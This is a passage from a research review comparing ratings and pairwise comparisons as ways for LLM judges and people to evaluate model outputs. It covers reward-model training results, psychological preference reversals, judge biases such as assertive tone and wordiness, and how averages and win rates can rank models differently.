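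Ties could also produce an interaction without any real change in preference, because each tie adds half a win and pulls a win rate towards 50%. In the fine-tuning variant, the original Alpaca was 13.1 points below 50% under comparison but only 8.1 points below under rating. If rating shrinks every gap by the same proportion, the comparison-trained model's lead of 5.9 points would fall to about 3.6 points, but it could not reverse.

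In the human result, the expected lead of 3.6 points and the observed deficit of 0.7 are 4.3 points apart, which is within the cautious margin for a gap between two models. The workers' verdicts are therefore compatible with a simpler explanation, that the comparison-trained model is better under both protocols and the ratings fail to show it. That explanation fits the RoBERTa variant poorly, because shrinkage would leave the comparison-trained model about 2 points ahead under rating, but it finished 5.7 points behind.

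### The same model as trainer and evaluator

The variants with the clearest reversals all used GPT-3.5 both to supply the training feedback and to judge the results, which is partly circular. A reward model fitted to GPT-3.5's ratings learns to predict which answers GPT-3.5 will rate highly, and GPT-3.5's later ratings of the selected answers test those predictions on new prompts. The same holds for comparisons. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs, so each reward model was likely to have some advantage under its own protocol.

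GPT-3.5's quirks could therefore produce the whole pattern. If GPT-3.5 gives high ratings to answers that open with a certain phrase, but the phrase doesn't affect its comparisons, the reward model trained on ratings will learn to select answers with that phrase. Those answers will then get high ratings from GPT-3.5 in the rating-based evaluation, even though they are no better.

Human evaluation answers half of this objection. The crowd workers supplied none of the training feedback, yet they also preferred the comparison-trained model when they compared answers. The reward model must have learned something from GPT-3.5's comparisons that people also value when comparing answers. But the workers rated the two models about equally, so their ratings don't show a matching advantage for the ratings-trained model. The claim that *each* protocol favours its own kind of training therefore rests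 mainly on GPT-3.5's judgments of responses selected to match its own preferences.

A cleaner test would use one judge for training feedback and another for evaluation, under both protocols. Using the same judge for both is still a real risk in practice, since developers often use related models for the two jobs. A developer who trains on a model's comparisons and reports a win rate from the same model's comparisons will probably see a larger improvement than another judge or protocol would show.

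### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

The reversal could come from whether the judge gives a score or makes a choice, or from whether the judge sees one response or two. A dataset from Nvidia, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), helps separate these possibilities. Annotators read two responses to a prompt and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

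After the researchers combined the verdicts of several annotators, the ratings and the choices agreed closely. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Ratings and choices agreed much less closely in the 2023 experiment, where separate groups of workers gave them and the raters saw one response at a time. The choices still showed some differences that the ratings missed, since the annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

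Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model scores a point when it ranks the better response higher. The best model trained on the ratings reached 93.0%, and a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices reached 91.5%.

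The standard loss doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so the researchers tried multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether annotators called the preferred response slightly better, better or much better. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other. The standard loss is 0.31, but if annotators called that response much better, the scaled loss is 0.94, and training pushes the two scores apart more strongly. With this change, the comparison-trained model reached 92.7%, almost the same as the ratings-trained one.

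Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. This suggests that the choice between a numerical rating and a preference was not the main cause of the 2023 reversal, since both formats led to similar reward models when annotators saw both responses each time. RewardBench provides only limited evidence, though, because it tests whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, not which of 64 similar responses it would pick.

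Ratings and choices also worked better together. A reward model trained first on ratings and then on choices reached 93.7%. When the researchers instead derived the second-stage choices from the ratings, the model reached 92.9%, no better than with ratings alone. The real choices evidently contained information that the ratings lacked.

### A similar pattern in newer models

The same paper contains a result that resembles evaluation inconsistency, although Wang and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model directly from pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. One copy learned from the annotators' choices and the other from ratings converted into choices. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo then judged both, along with the original model:

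| Model | MT-Bench (rating out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (comparison) | Arena-Hard (comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Trained on choices | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Trained on converted ratings | 8.61 | 32.6% | 47.7% |

The copy trained on choices leads by 7.8 and 5.1 points in the evaluations that use comparisons, but by only 0.05 points out of 10 on MT-Bench. A clear lead under comparison almost disappears under rating, as in the human evaluation of 2023.

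The copy trained on converted ratings scores higher than the original model on MT-Bench but lower in both comparison-based evaluations, by 5.5 and 8.0 points, which is well outside the reported margins. A second pair of models, trained with a reinforcement learning method called PPO, shows the same contrast between evaluations, but the two reward models used to train them differed in more than the type of feedback.

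The protocol is not the only possible cause. The three benchmarks use different prompts, and more than half of Arena-Hard's are about coding. The researchers also used MT-Bench to decide which version of each trained model to keep, which would favour the trained models on that benchmark. The table shows that this kind of reversal can occur with a far stronger model than Alpaca-7B, but a test of the protocol itself would have to hold the prompts fixed, as the 2023 experiment did.

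### Feedback that records the size of a difference

A plain comparison counts a spelling correction and the removal of dangerous medical advice as one win each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this loss of information can make it impossible to identify the better model. Suppose model A is better on a medical question and model B is better on a request for a poem. One user cares mostly about the medical question and prefers A overall, while another cares mostly about the poem and prefers B. Both users give identical comparisons on the two prompts, so a training method that sees only these comparisons must produce the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

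Their remedy is *cardinal* feedback, which measures how much better one response is. Annotators read two responses and stated how much they would pay to go from one to the other, though no money changed hands. If *w* is that amount and *r* is the reward model's score, the loss is:

```
cardinal loss = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − w ]²
```

This combines features of the two objectives from 2023. It uses squared error, like the ratings loss, but applies it to the difference between two responses, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the points on a rating scale have equal value (a response rated 5 may not be five times as good as one rated 1), so they did not simply use ratings.

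In a small test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training with the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training with choices alone. This is good evidence that the size of a difference matters when judging a model across several prompts.

The results from full training are more tentative. On new pairs that differed mainly in style, a model trained on choices favoured the better response 66.7% of the time, and one trained on amounts did so 55.6% of the time. On pairs that differed in substance, the model trained on amounts did better, with 47.2% against 44.8%. Training on amounts seems to have made the model less sensitive to style and more sensitive to substance, but both figures for substance are below the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on amounts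 also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard, 5.9% against 3.8%, but the difference is within the margin of error for 500 prompts.

Arena-Hard uses comparisons, so that last result does not fit a simple rule that each evaluation favours its own kind of training. It also does not contradict the 2023 experiment, because this study's annotators saw both responses. The study does point to a limitation of that experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues turned both ratings and comparisons into wins and losses. Neither win rate could show whether one model had made fewer but more important improvements.

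Ratings and comparisons can also lead to similar behaviour if they reflect the same underlying standard. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for ten control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk. They used squared error for ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons, and computed both kinds of feedback from one true reward. Several types of feedback gave competitive results, and the best one varied between tasks. The simulated judge could make random errors, but unlike GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers, it could not apply different standards when rating and comparing.

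### Why a good score may not pick the best response

Best-of-n requires a judge to pick the best answer to each prompt, which is an unusual demand. Landesberg tested how well GPT-5's ratings identify that answer on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four good candidate answers. The test used the dataset's quality labels as the standard.

The study's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68:

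```
average of a random pick:        0.74
best possible pick:              0.90
average of the judge's picks:    0.77
recovery:                        (0.77 − 0.74) / (0.90 − 0.74) = 19%
```

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet across all prompts and answers, its ratings correlated with the labels at 0.47, which many developers would consider adequate.

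The two results are compatible because most of the agreement between GPT-5 and the labels came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got better answers than others from every model, and both GPT-5's ratings and the labels reflected this. Such differences accounted for 74% of the variation in the ratings and 81% of the variation in the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between ratings and labels was only 0.27. In addition, at least two answers tied for the top score in 99% of cases, so the pick was often random.

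This suggests one reason why the ratings-trained model did worse under human comparison in 2023. If GPT-3.5's ratings also varied mainly between prompts, much of the ratings loss would have come from differences that best-of-64 cannot use, because it chooses among responses to the same prompt. Those differences would not have affected the comparison loss. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Landesberg did not train reward models. It could also explain only the result under human comparison, which is half of the reversal, because a model that selects better responses should win under both protocols.

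When GPT-5 chose between two answers, direct comparisons raised its recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on the 7,000 pairs described earlier, some of which were easy. With four answers, the results conflict. When judges compared all six possible pairs for each prompt instead of rating the answers, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40. In a larger exploratory test, comparisons raised GPT-5's recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but nearly all the prompts lacked some of the six comparisons. The 40-prompt test is also hard to generalise from, because GPT-5's ratings did far better in it than in the main test.

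The choice of judge also had a large effect. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery from ratings ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. A weakness found in one judge's ratings may therefore be much smaller in another's.

The test closest to best-of-64 used four answers from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini rated them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the standard. Recovery was 2.2%, barely better than a random pick, but the test had only 24 prompts. The 2023 reward models instead learned from thousands of verdicts, which can average out the noise in individual verdicts, and they beat a random pick under both protocols.

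### No replication with recent models

No one appears to have repeated the full 2023 experiment with language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is by Tripathi and colleagues, who gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 judges the same responses under both protocols. But they created the differences between responses by rewriting them, rather than by training one model on ratings and another on comparisons.

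A replication would be inexpensive by current standards, since the original feedback from GPT-3.5 cost $750. It would need several thousand test prompts to measure gaps of one or two points, and at least one evaluator that had supplied none of the training feedback. Until someone runs it, the direct evidence that each protocol favours its own kind of training comes from Alpaca-7B, with all the training feedback supplied by GPT-3.5.

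## What judges attend to when two answers are side by side

Seeing a second answer can change what a judge notices about the first. Psychologists found this effect in people in the 1990s, and their explanation helps predict which answers do better in comparisons and which in ratings.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied *preference reversals*, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they express their preference. In the best-known example, one gamble offers a good chance of a small prize and the other offers a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second, apparently because naming a price makes them think about the size of the prize.

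The cause of that reversal is the form of the response, a choice or a price. Preferences can also reverse when the form stays the same but people see the options together (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*). Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one. Their average offers were:

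| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

The $4 gap between the students who saw a single dictionary could be due to chance, but the change from one row to the other is much too large to be explained that way.

Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by the condition of its cover. Students who see both realise that one has twice as many entries, and they give the number of entries more weight. In general, a trait that is hard to evaluate on its own matters more when people can compare options.

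If that is right, the reversal should disappear once people can value the difficult trait without a comparison. Hsee tested this with two CD players, and *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers. One player had clearer sound, with 0.003% distortion, but held only 5 discs, while the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. Students who saw both players offered more for the clearer one ($228 against $204). When each student saw only one, offers were higher for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). Hsee told other students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, and they offered more for the clearer player whether they saw both ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

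The same kind of information also spreads ratings out. Hsee and colleagues asked students to rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. Without further information, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Language models that rate single answers seem to have a similar problem. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings bunch near the top of the scale because most answers look strong in isolation.

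The findings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also fit this account. Painting experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The improvement was largest for overall quality and *yijing*, a painting's mood or artistic conception, and smallest for use of colour. A written rubric gives less guidance on scoring mood than colour, so a second painting to compare helps more with mood.

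A judge can see that an answer breaks an obvious rule, such as a word limit, without reading another answer. It is harder to judge how thorough or interesting an answer is without a better or worse one to compare it with. Judges comparing two answers will therefore probably give more weight to detail and style, and relatively less to obvious faults, than judges rating one answer alone. Neither protocol is always better, because extra detail can be useful or just padding.

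### The reasons annotators gave

Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their verdicts on two responses to each of 50 instructions. Separate groups gave the ratings and the comparisons, with three people judging each item. Three of the published examples involve a conflict between the protocols:

| Task | Rating of response 1 | Rating of response 2 | Winner of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
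| Write a fill-in-the-blank question using "peeling" | 4 | 2 | Response 2, by two votes to one |
| Write a question about how often an event happens | 6 | 7 | Response 1, by two votes to one |
| Explain what Age of Empires is, from a given text | 5 | 4 | Response 2, by three votes to none |

In the "peeling" task, the question had to be 15 to 30 words long, contain a blank, mention PersonX and PersonY once each, and have PersonX as the answer. Neither response contained a blank. Response 1 asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges and added that person X was the expert. Response 2 told a longer story in which PersonY begs for a sip of orange juice, then asked who was peeling the orange and gave the answer.

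The people who rated response 2 gave it a 2, a 1 and a 2, objecting that it repeated the names and exceeded the word limit. Those who rated response 1 also noticed broken rules but gave it two 4s and a 5. In the comparison, the two people who preferred response 2 didn't mention the broken rules. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it made a riddle and found response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". The third person chose response 1 because response 2 gave away the answer to its riddle.

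This fits Hsee's account well. Broken rules are easy to see in a single response, but they did little to distinguish two responses that both failed the task. Whether a response seems boring depends on what it is compared with, and the annotator who used the word "boring" also wrote "in comparison".

Similarly, in the Age of Empires example, response 2 copied the source text almost word for word until it hit the length limit, while response 1 summarised it and was also cut off. All three people who compared the responses preferred response 2 for its detail. Among those who rated response 2 alone, one gave it a score of 2 for copying and another complained that it didn't summarise or interpret anything.

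But comparisons can also expose a broken rule, because a second response can draw attention to whatever differs between the two. One instruction asked for a question about frequency and prohibited any explicit mention of the answer in the text. Two people who compared the responses seem to have rejected response 2 for breaking this rule, although everyone who rated it alone was satisfied and gave it a 6 or a 7.

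Bansal and colleagues explain the conflict between ratings and comparisons partly by the density of the answers, but they describe the effect in opposite directions. In the abstract, they write that people rate denser responses higher and pay more attention to accuracy when comparing. In discussing the "peeling" example, they write that people who compared the responses liked the denser one, while people who rated it penalised its density. None of the nine annotators in that example mentions density. In the larger set of comparisons, the winning and losing responses had about the same average length and number of different words, whether people or GPT-3.5 judged them. The claim about density therefore has little support in either direction.

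The explanations are also a small, selected sample, and people don't always know why they prefer something. These explanations illustrate how the protocols can lead to different verdicts, but experiments that change one trait at a time are better evidence of what influences a judge.

### Attractive answers that break the instructions

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested language models on answers designed to mislead them. They used 319 pairs from a dataset called LLMBar-Adversarial. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. The researchers also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict:

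| Judge | Adversarial pairs: rating | Adversarial pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: rating | Ordinary pairs: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Rating answers separately was more accurate on the adversarial pairs, while comparing them directly was more accurate on the ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5 compared the adversarial pairs, it systematically chose the misleading answer and was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Rating the answers separately removed this bias but raised its accuracy only to about chance, so it still could not reliably identify which answer followed the instruction.

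The advantage of ratings shrinks as the judges become more accurate, from about 52 of the 319 adversarial pairs for GPT-3.5 to 6 for GPT-4o. The large gap for GPT-3.5 is especially relevant to the 2023 experiment, which used that model as a judge.

The contrast between the datasets may partly reflect how the ratings were produced. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted averages for the adversarial pairs, which almost never tie, but used the judge's stated score for MT-Bench, which ties much more often. Finer ratings might have narrowed the 17-point gap for GPT-4o on ordinary pairs.

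To find out why comparisons fail on adversarial pairs, the researchers asked judges to explain each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they reviewed, the judge correctly described the flaws in the answer it chose but gave them too little weight. Asking for explanations did not solve the problem, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 36.1% to 31.7%.

Jeong and colleagues relate this to psychological research from the 1970s, in which people simplified complex choices by attending to superficial features. Hsee's mechanism is different because his students learned something useful from the second dictionary, whereas a person simplifying a choice may ignore something important. Either mechanism could make style matter more in a comparison, so the accuracy figures alone don't show which one is responsible, or whether language models share either one with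 people.

### Reasoning about each answer separately

The researchers' remedy, PREPAIR, combines the two protocols. The judge first reads the instruction with answer A and writes an analysis of that answer alone. In a separate query, it does the same for answer B. Finally, it receives the instruction, both answers and both analyses, and chooses the better answer. This takes three queries instead of one, but the judge can reuse each analysis when it compares that answer with a different one.

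PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges relative to each judge's starting accuracy, or about 11 percentage points.

In a control condition, the judge wrote a separate analysis of each answer in the same format as in PREPAIR, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% this way, compared with 54.2% with PREPAIR. For this judge, nearly all of PREPAIR's benefit came from analysing each answer before seeing the other. GPT-4o scored 86.2% under both conditions.

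On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PREPAIR had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini by 3.1 points and that of GPT-4 by 2.6. The method is therefore most useful when a fairly weak judge compares answers that may be misleading.

### Distracted evaluation

Jeong and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was better. Tripathi and colleagues also asked what happens when two answers are equally good but differ in style. They define *distracted evaluation* as a change in the verdict caused by a distractor feature, a trait irrelevant to the criterion the judge was told to use. An undistracted judge should treat an answer and a restyled version of it alike if they are equally good by that criterion.

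They tested three distractor features: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language (*prolixity*), and excessive agreeableness or flattery (*sycophancy*). The judges were small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers excluded GPT models as judges because they had written or modified the answers, strongly favoured answers in one position, and did not provide the probabilities the method needed.

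The first test used 400 prompts that each asked a question and set three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword. A program could check whether an answer followed the rules. The judges' instructions told them to assess only the formatting, so an answer and its restyled version should have tied if both followed all three rules. The percentages of ties were:

| Judge | Comparisons | Ratings |
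|---|---|---|
| Small Llama (3B) | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Small Qwen (3B) | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Large Llama (70B) | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Large Qwen (72B) | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The comparison prompt allowed ties, but the judges almost always picked a winner. They often chose the restyled answer. The larger models were most likely to prefer an assertive tone, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

The second test used real answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the loser without changing its factual content, and asked the judge again. In one example, the original answer to an arithmetic problem says that 15 people boarded a bus, when the correct answer is 38. The assertive version begins "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

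Restyling turned the losing answer into the winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of the verdicts implied by ratings. All three distractor features had similar effects. Using a larger judge didn't consistently help. In comparisons, the average share of reversals rose from 32.8% with the small Llama model to 37.8% with the large one, but fell from 38.0% with the small Qwen model to 32.3% with the large one.

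Not every reversal in this second test is a mistake. Many MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and tone may be part of a good answer to them. A rewrite can also make an explanation clearer. Tripathi and colleagues measured how much the verdicts changed, not whether they became less accurate. The formatting test is stronger evidence of distraction because its criterion excludes tone.

They also tested whether the effect could change a leaderboard. They calculated Elo scores, a chess rating based on wins and losses, from judges' verdicts on six models' MT-Bench answers. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) more assertive and repeated the evaluation. These models rose considerably in the ranking when the judges compared answers, but moved less when the judges rated them.

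Ratings gave a steadier ranking, but it was probably wrong about the best model. The three lowest-ranked models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, although GPT-4 was by most accounts the strongest of the six.

A judge's verdict on two answers can depend on which other answers it sees, even without restyling. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D. When A and B came first in the list, the 70-billion-parameter judge changed how it ranked them relative to each other in 7.1% of cases, and the smaller judge did so in 10.5%. When the third answer (C or D) came first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these changes may be random, but the higher rates suggest that the third answer also influenced how the judges ranked the other two.

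### Do ratings resist distraction or just miss differences?

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ratings are more robust, but a coarse scale could produce the same results. Suppose an assertive tone would raise a judge's score for an answer from 5.1 to 5.4. If the judge can only give whole numbers, the rating stays at 5 and the judge appears unaffected by tone. But a small factual correction with the same effect would also leave the rating at 5. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would tie all equally good pairs and never be swayed by irrelevant features, but its ratings would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

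An experiment can show that ratings are robust only if it also shows that they detect real differences. Tripathi and colleagues did this for formatting by writing worse answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and making some of them more assertive. Without the change in tone, the two large judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the answers or rated them separately. When the worse answer was more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of ratings hardly changed.

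Jeong and colleagues' results on adversarial pairs also support robustness as the explanation. Ratings almost never tied, and a judge was counted correct only if it rated the better answer higher, so insensitivity could not have helped it. Ratings still scored 10 points higher than comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and 5 points higher for GPT-4.

Both tests involve answers that break an instruction, a fault a judge can find in a single answer. Ratings often do worse when the difference is subtler. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusts language models to emphasize particular values. Comparisons detected the adjustments, with win rates of 55–65%. Ratings from 0 to 10 were almost useless for this purpose, since the strength of the adjustment explained less than 3% of the variation in scores. The two measures are hard to compare directly, though, and a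 55% win rate is itself a small effect.

The same difficulty arises with images. In *GenArena* (2026), a small Qwen model rated pairs of images in which one was known to be better. It gave both images the same rating in 23.5% of pairs and rated the worse image higher in another 18.2%. These ties were errors, unlike ties in the formatting test, where the two answers were equally good.

Even when ties are excluded, ratings are not always more accurate than comparisons. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's ratings matched the quality labels on 75.2% of the pairs where both the ratings and the labels had a winner. Its comparisons matched on 81.1% of such pairs, even though they produced far fewer ties. Most of the answers were ordinary ones rather than attempts to mislead the judge, so the result agrees with what Jeong and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

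### Tests from 2026

Newer judges still have biases, although most recent studies measure them under only one protocol. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 83.9% of the unaltered items correctly, but its susceptibility ranged from 1.7% to 22.1% depending on the bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for longer answers varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judges may fail for another's.

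A newer model isn't always a better judge. In *RankJudge* (2026), a test in which judges compare whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more accurate than its successor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 can adjust how much it reasons, and it often reached a verdict after too little reasoning. Changing the prompt did not close the gap.

The most direct recent comparison of the two protocols concerns speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge the quality of audio recordings, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers changed one property of a recording at a time and collected ratings, comparisons or both, depending on what each model could do.

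One test compared recordings with copies that were 6 decibels louder but otherwise identical. All five judges that could make comparisons preferred the louder version, choosing it 57.8% of the time on average. Loudness had no consistent effect on ratings. One judge rated both versions the same even though it preferred the louder one in comparisons, and the differences in the Gemini models' ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. Human listeners also preferred the louder version in comparisons, choosing it 61.2% of the time.

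A second test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one of them worded more richly. In comparisons, the judges chose the richer sentence 70.7% of the time. Human listeners chose it 54.7% of the time, a preference that could be due to chance. Length did not explain the judges' preference, since they preferred the original plain recording to versions of it lengthened with silence or repeated words. Ratings again showed no consistent advantage for the richer sentence.

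Emotion did significantly change the ratings of four of the five judges that gave them. So rating recordings one at a time hides some irrelevant influences but doesn't remove them all. Huo and colleagues recommend evening out obvious properties such as loudness before judging, and using both protocols where possible.

Better instructions may improve ratings by giving judges a standard, much as information about the usual range did for people in Hsee's test with the CD players. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rated answers against a detailed rubric. Longer answers gained no advantage, and short ones covered the whole range of quality. The judges also showed no clear preference for answers from their own model family. Average scores for the two families' answers differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges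 did not also compare the answers side by side, so the rubric, the newer judges or the rating protocol could each explain this result.

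## From single verdicts to a ranking: averages and the choice of reference model

The reversals described so far come from judges whose verdicts change with the protocol. Two models can also swap places when the judge is perfectly consistent, because the ranking can depend on how its verdicts on single prompts are combined into a result for each model.

### One set of ratings, two rankings

Suppose a judge rates models X and Y on four prompts and, when comparing two answers, always picks the one it would rate higher. Of the two available reference models, one gets a 4 on every prompt and the other gets a 6.

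| | Ratings on the four prompts | Mean rating | Win rate against the 4 | Win rate against the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 75% | 0% |
| Y | 4, 4, 4, 7 | 4.75 | 62.5% | 25% |

Y has the higher mean score. X leads when each is compared with the weaker reference model, because X beats that model on three prompts, while Y beats it on one and ties on three. Y leads when the stronger reference model is used, because it wins one prompt and X wins none.

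The mean reflects the size of each difference, so Y's six-point lead on the last prompt outweighs its one-point deficits on the other three. A win rate ignores size. Against the reference response that scores 4, each of X's 5s counts as a full win, and its 1 counts as a loss, just as a 3 would. Against the one that scores 6, X's 5s and its 1 all count as losses. Frequent small leads over the other model therefore help a model's win rate if they put its responses above the reference, while rare large leads and deficits have more effect on its mean.

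The difference between average ratings and win rates cannot explain the 2023 reversal, because that experiment used win rates against the same DaVinci-003 answers under both protocols. But it could explain part of the contrast between MT-Bench, which averages ratings, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use win rates. The Nvidia model that improved on MT-Bench and got worse on the other two may have given much better answers to a few questions and slightly worse answers to many others.

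### Frequent small wins or a few large ones

In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured how often the two summaries disagree, using 296 existing sets of results from translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. Automatic metrics had scored each output by comparing it with a gold answer. They ranked the systems by mean score, then by a Bradley-Terry fit to the wins and losses that the same scores implied. The two methods ordered 9% of pairs of systems differently and disagreed about the best system in 40% of the sets (the paper's abstract gives about 30%). Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a point.

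Ranking two systems by mean score depends on the average difference between their ratings, while ranking them by number of wins depends on the median difference. In the example above, X's ratings minus Y's are +1, +1, +1 and −6. The average is −0.75, which favours Y, and the median is +1, which favours X.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend counting wins, partly because a single faulty score can decide a mean. They also argue that anyone who trusts the mean when it disagrees with the win count must believe the better system does worse on most of the test. If the hard prompts matter more, they say, the test should contain more of them.

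That reply works for hard prompts, which a test designer can usually recognise in advance, but less well for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand answers, a representative test will contain few or no such answers, and each one will count as a single loss. Adding prompts of that kind helps only if the designer already knows what triggers the failure.

Counting wins makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median for 4,507 models was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it averaged win rates against all rivals. Training on a task can greatly raise a model's score on it, but earns it at most one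 win over each rival.

### What an average rating assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that an average rating can misrepresent what people prefer, even when each person rates honestly. Borrowing from economics, they treat a language model as a lottery over texts, since a user may get a good answer or a bad one. A rating estimates the *utility* of one text, or its benefit to a person, and the average rating estimates the expected utility of the lottery.

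John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that ranking lotteries by expected utility gives a person's true preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, *independence*, requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a counterexample. Suppose a company prefers model X to model Y, and neither produces offensive text. If some offensive text is mixed into the output of both, the company may be unable to use either model and may no longer care which is better, even though X's expected utility is still higher.

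The other assumptions concern the scale. Averaging treats every step as equally valuable, but a judge may not. Suppose that 5 is the lowest rating for an answer that needs no corrections, and that the step from 4 to 5 is worth three times as much as any other. On a scale with equal units, ratings of 1, 4, 5 and 7 are then worth 1, 4, 7 and 9, and the order of X and Y reverses:

```
X:  (7 + 7 + 7 + 1) / 4 = 5.5
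Y:  (4 + 4 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 5.25
```

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

Rounding can reverse a preference even when the steps on the rating scale are equal. Suppose a reader values X's two stories at 2.9 each and Y's at 2.1 and 3.1, and rounds every value up to a whole number. X is better on average, 2.9 to 2.6, but after rounding Y scores higher, 3.5 to 3. This can happen only if the true averages differ by less than one point, and differences that small are common when a new model improves slightly on an old one. Over many prompts, the rounding errors should largely cancel unless they differ systematically between the two models.

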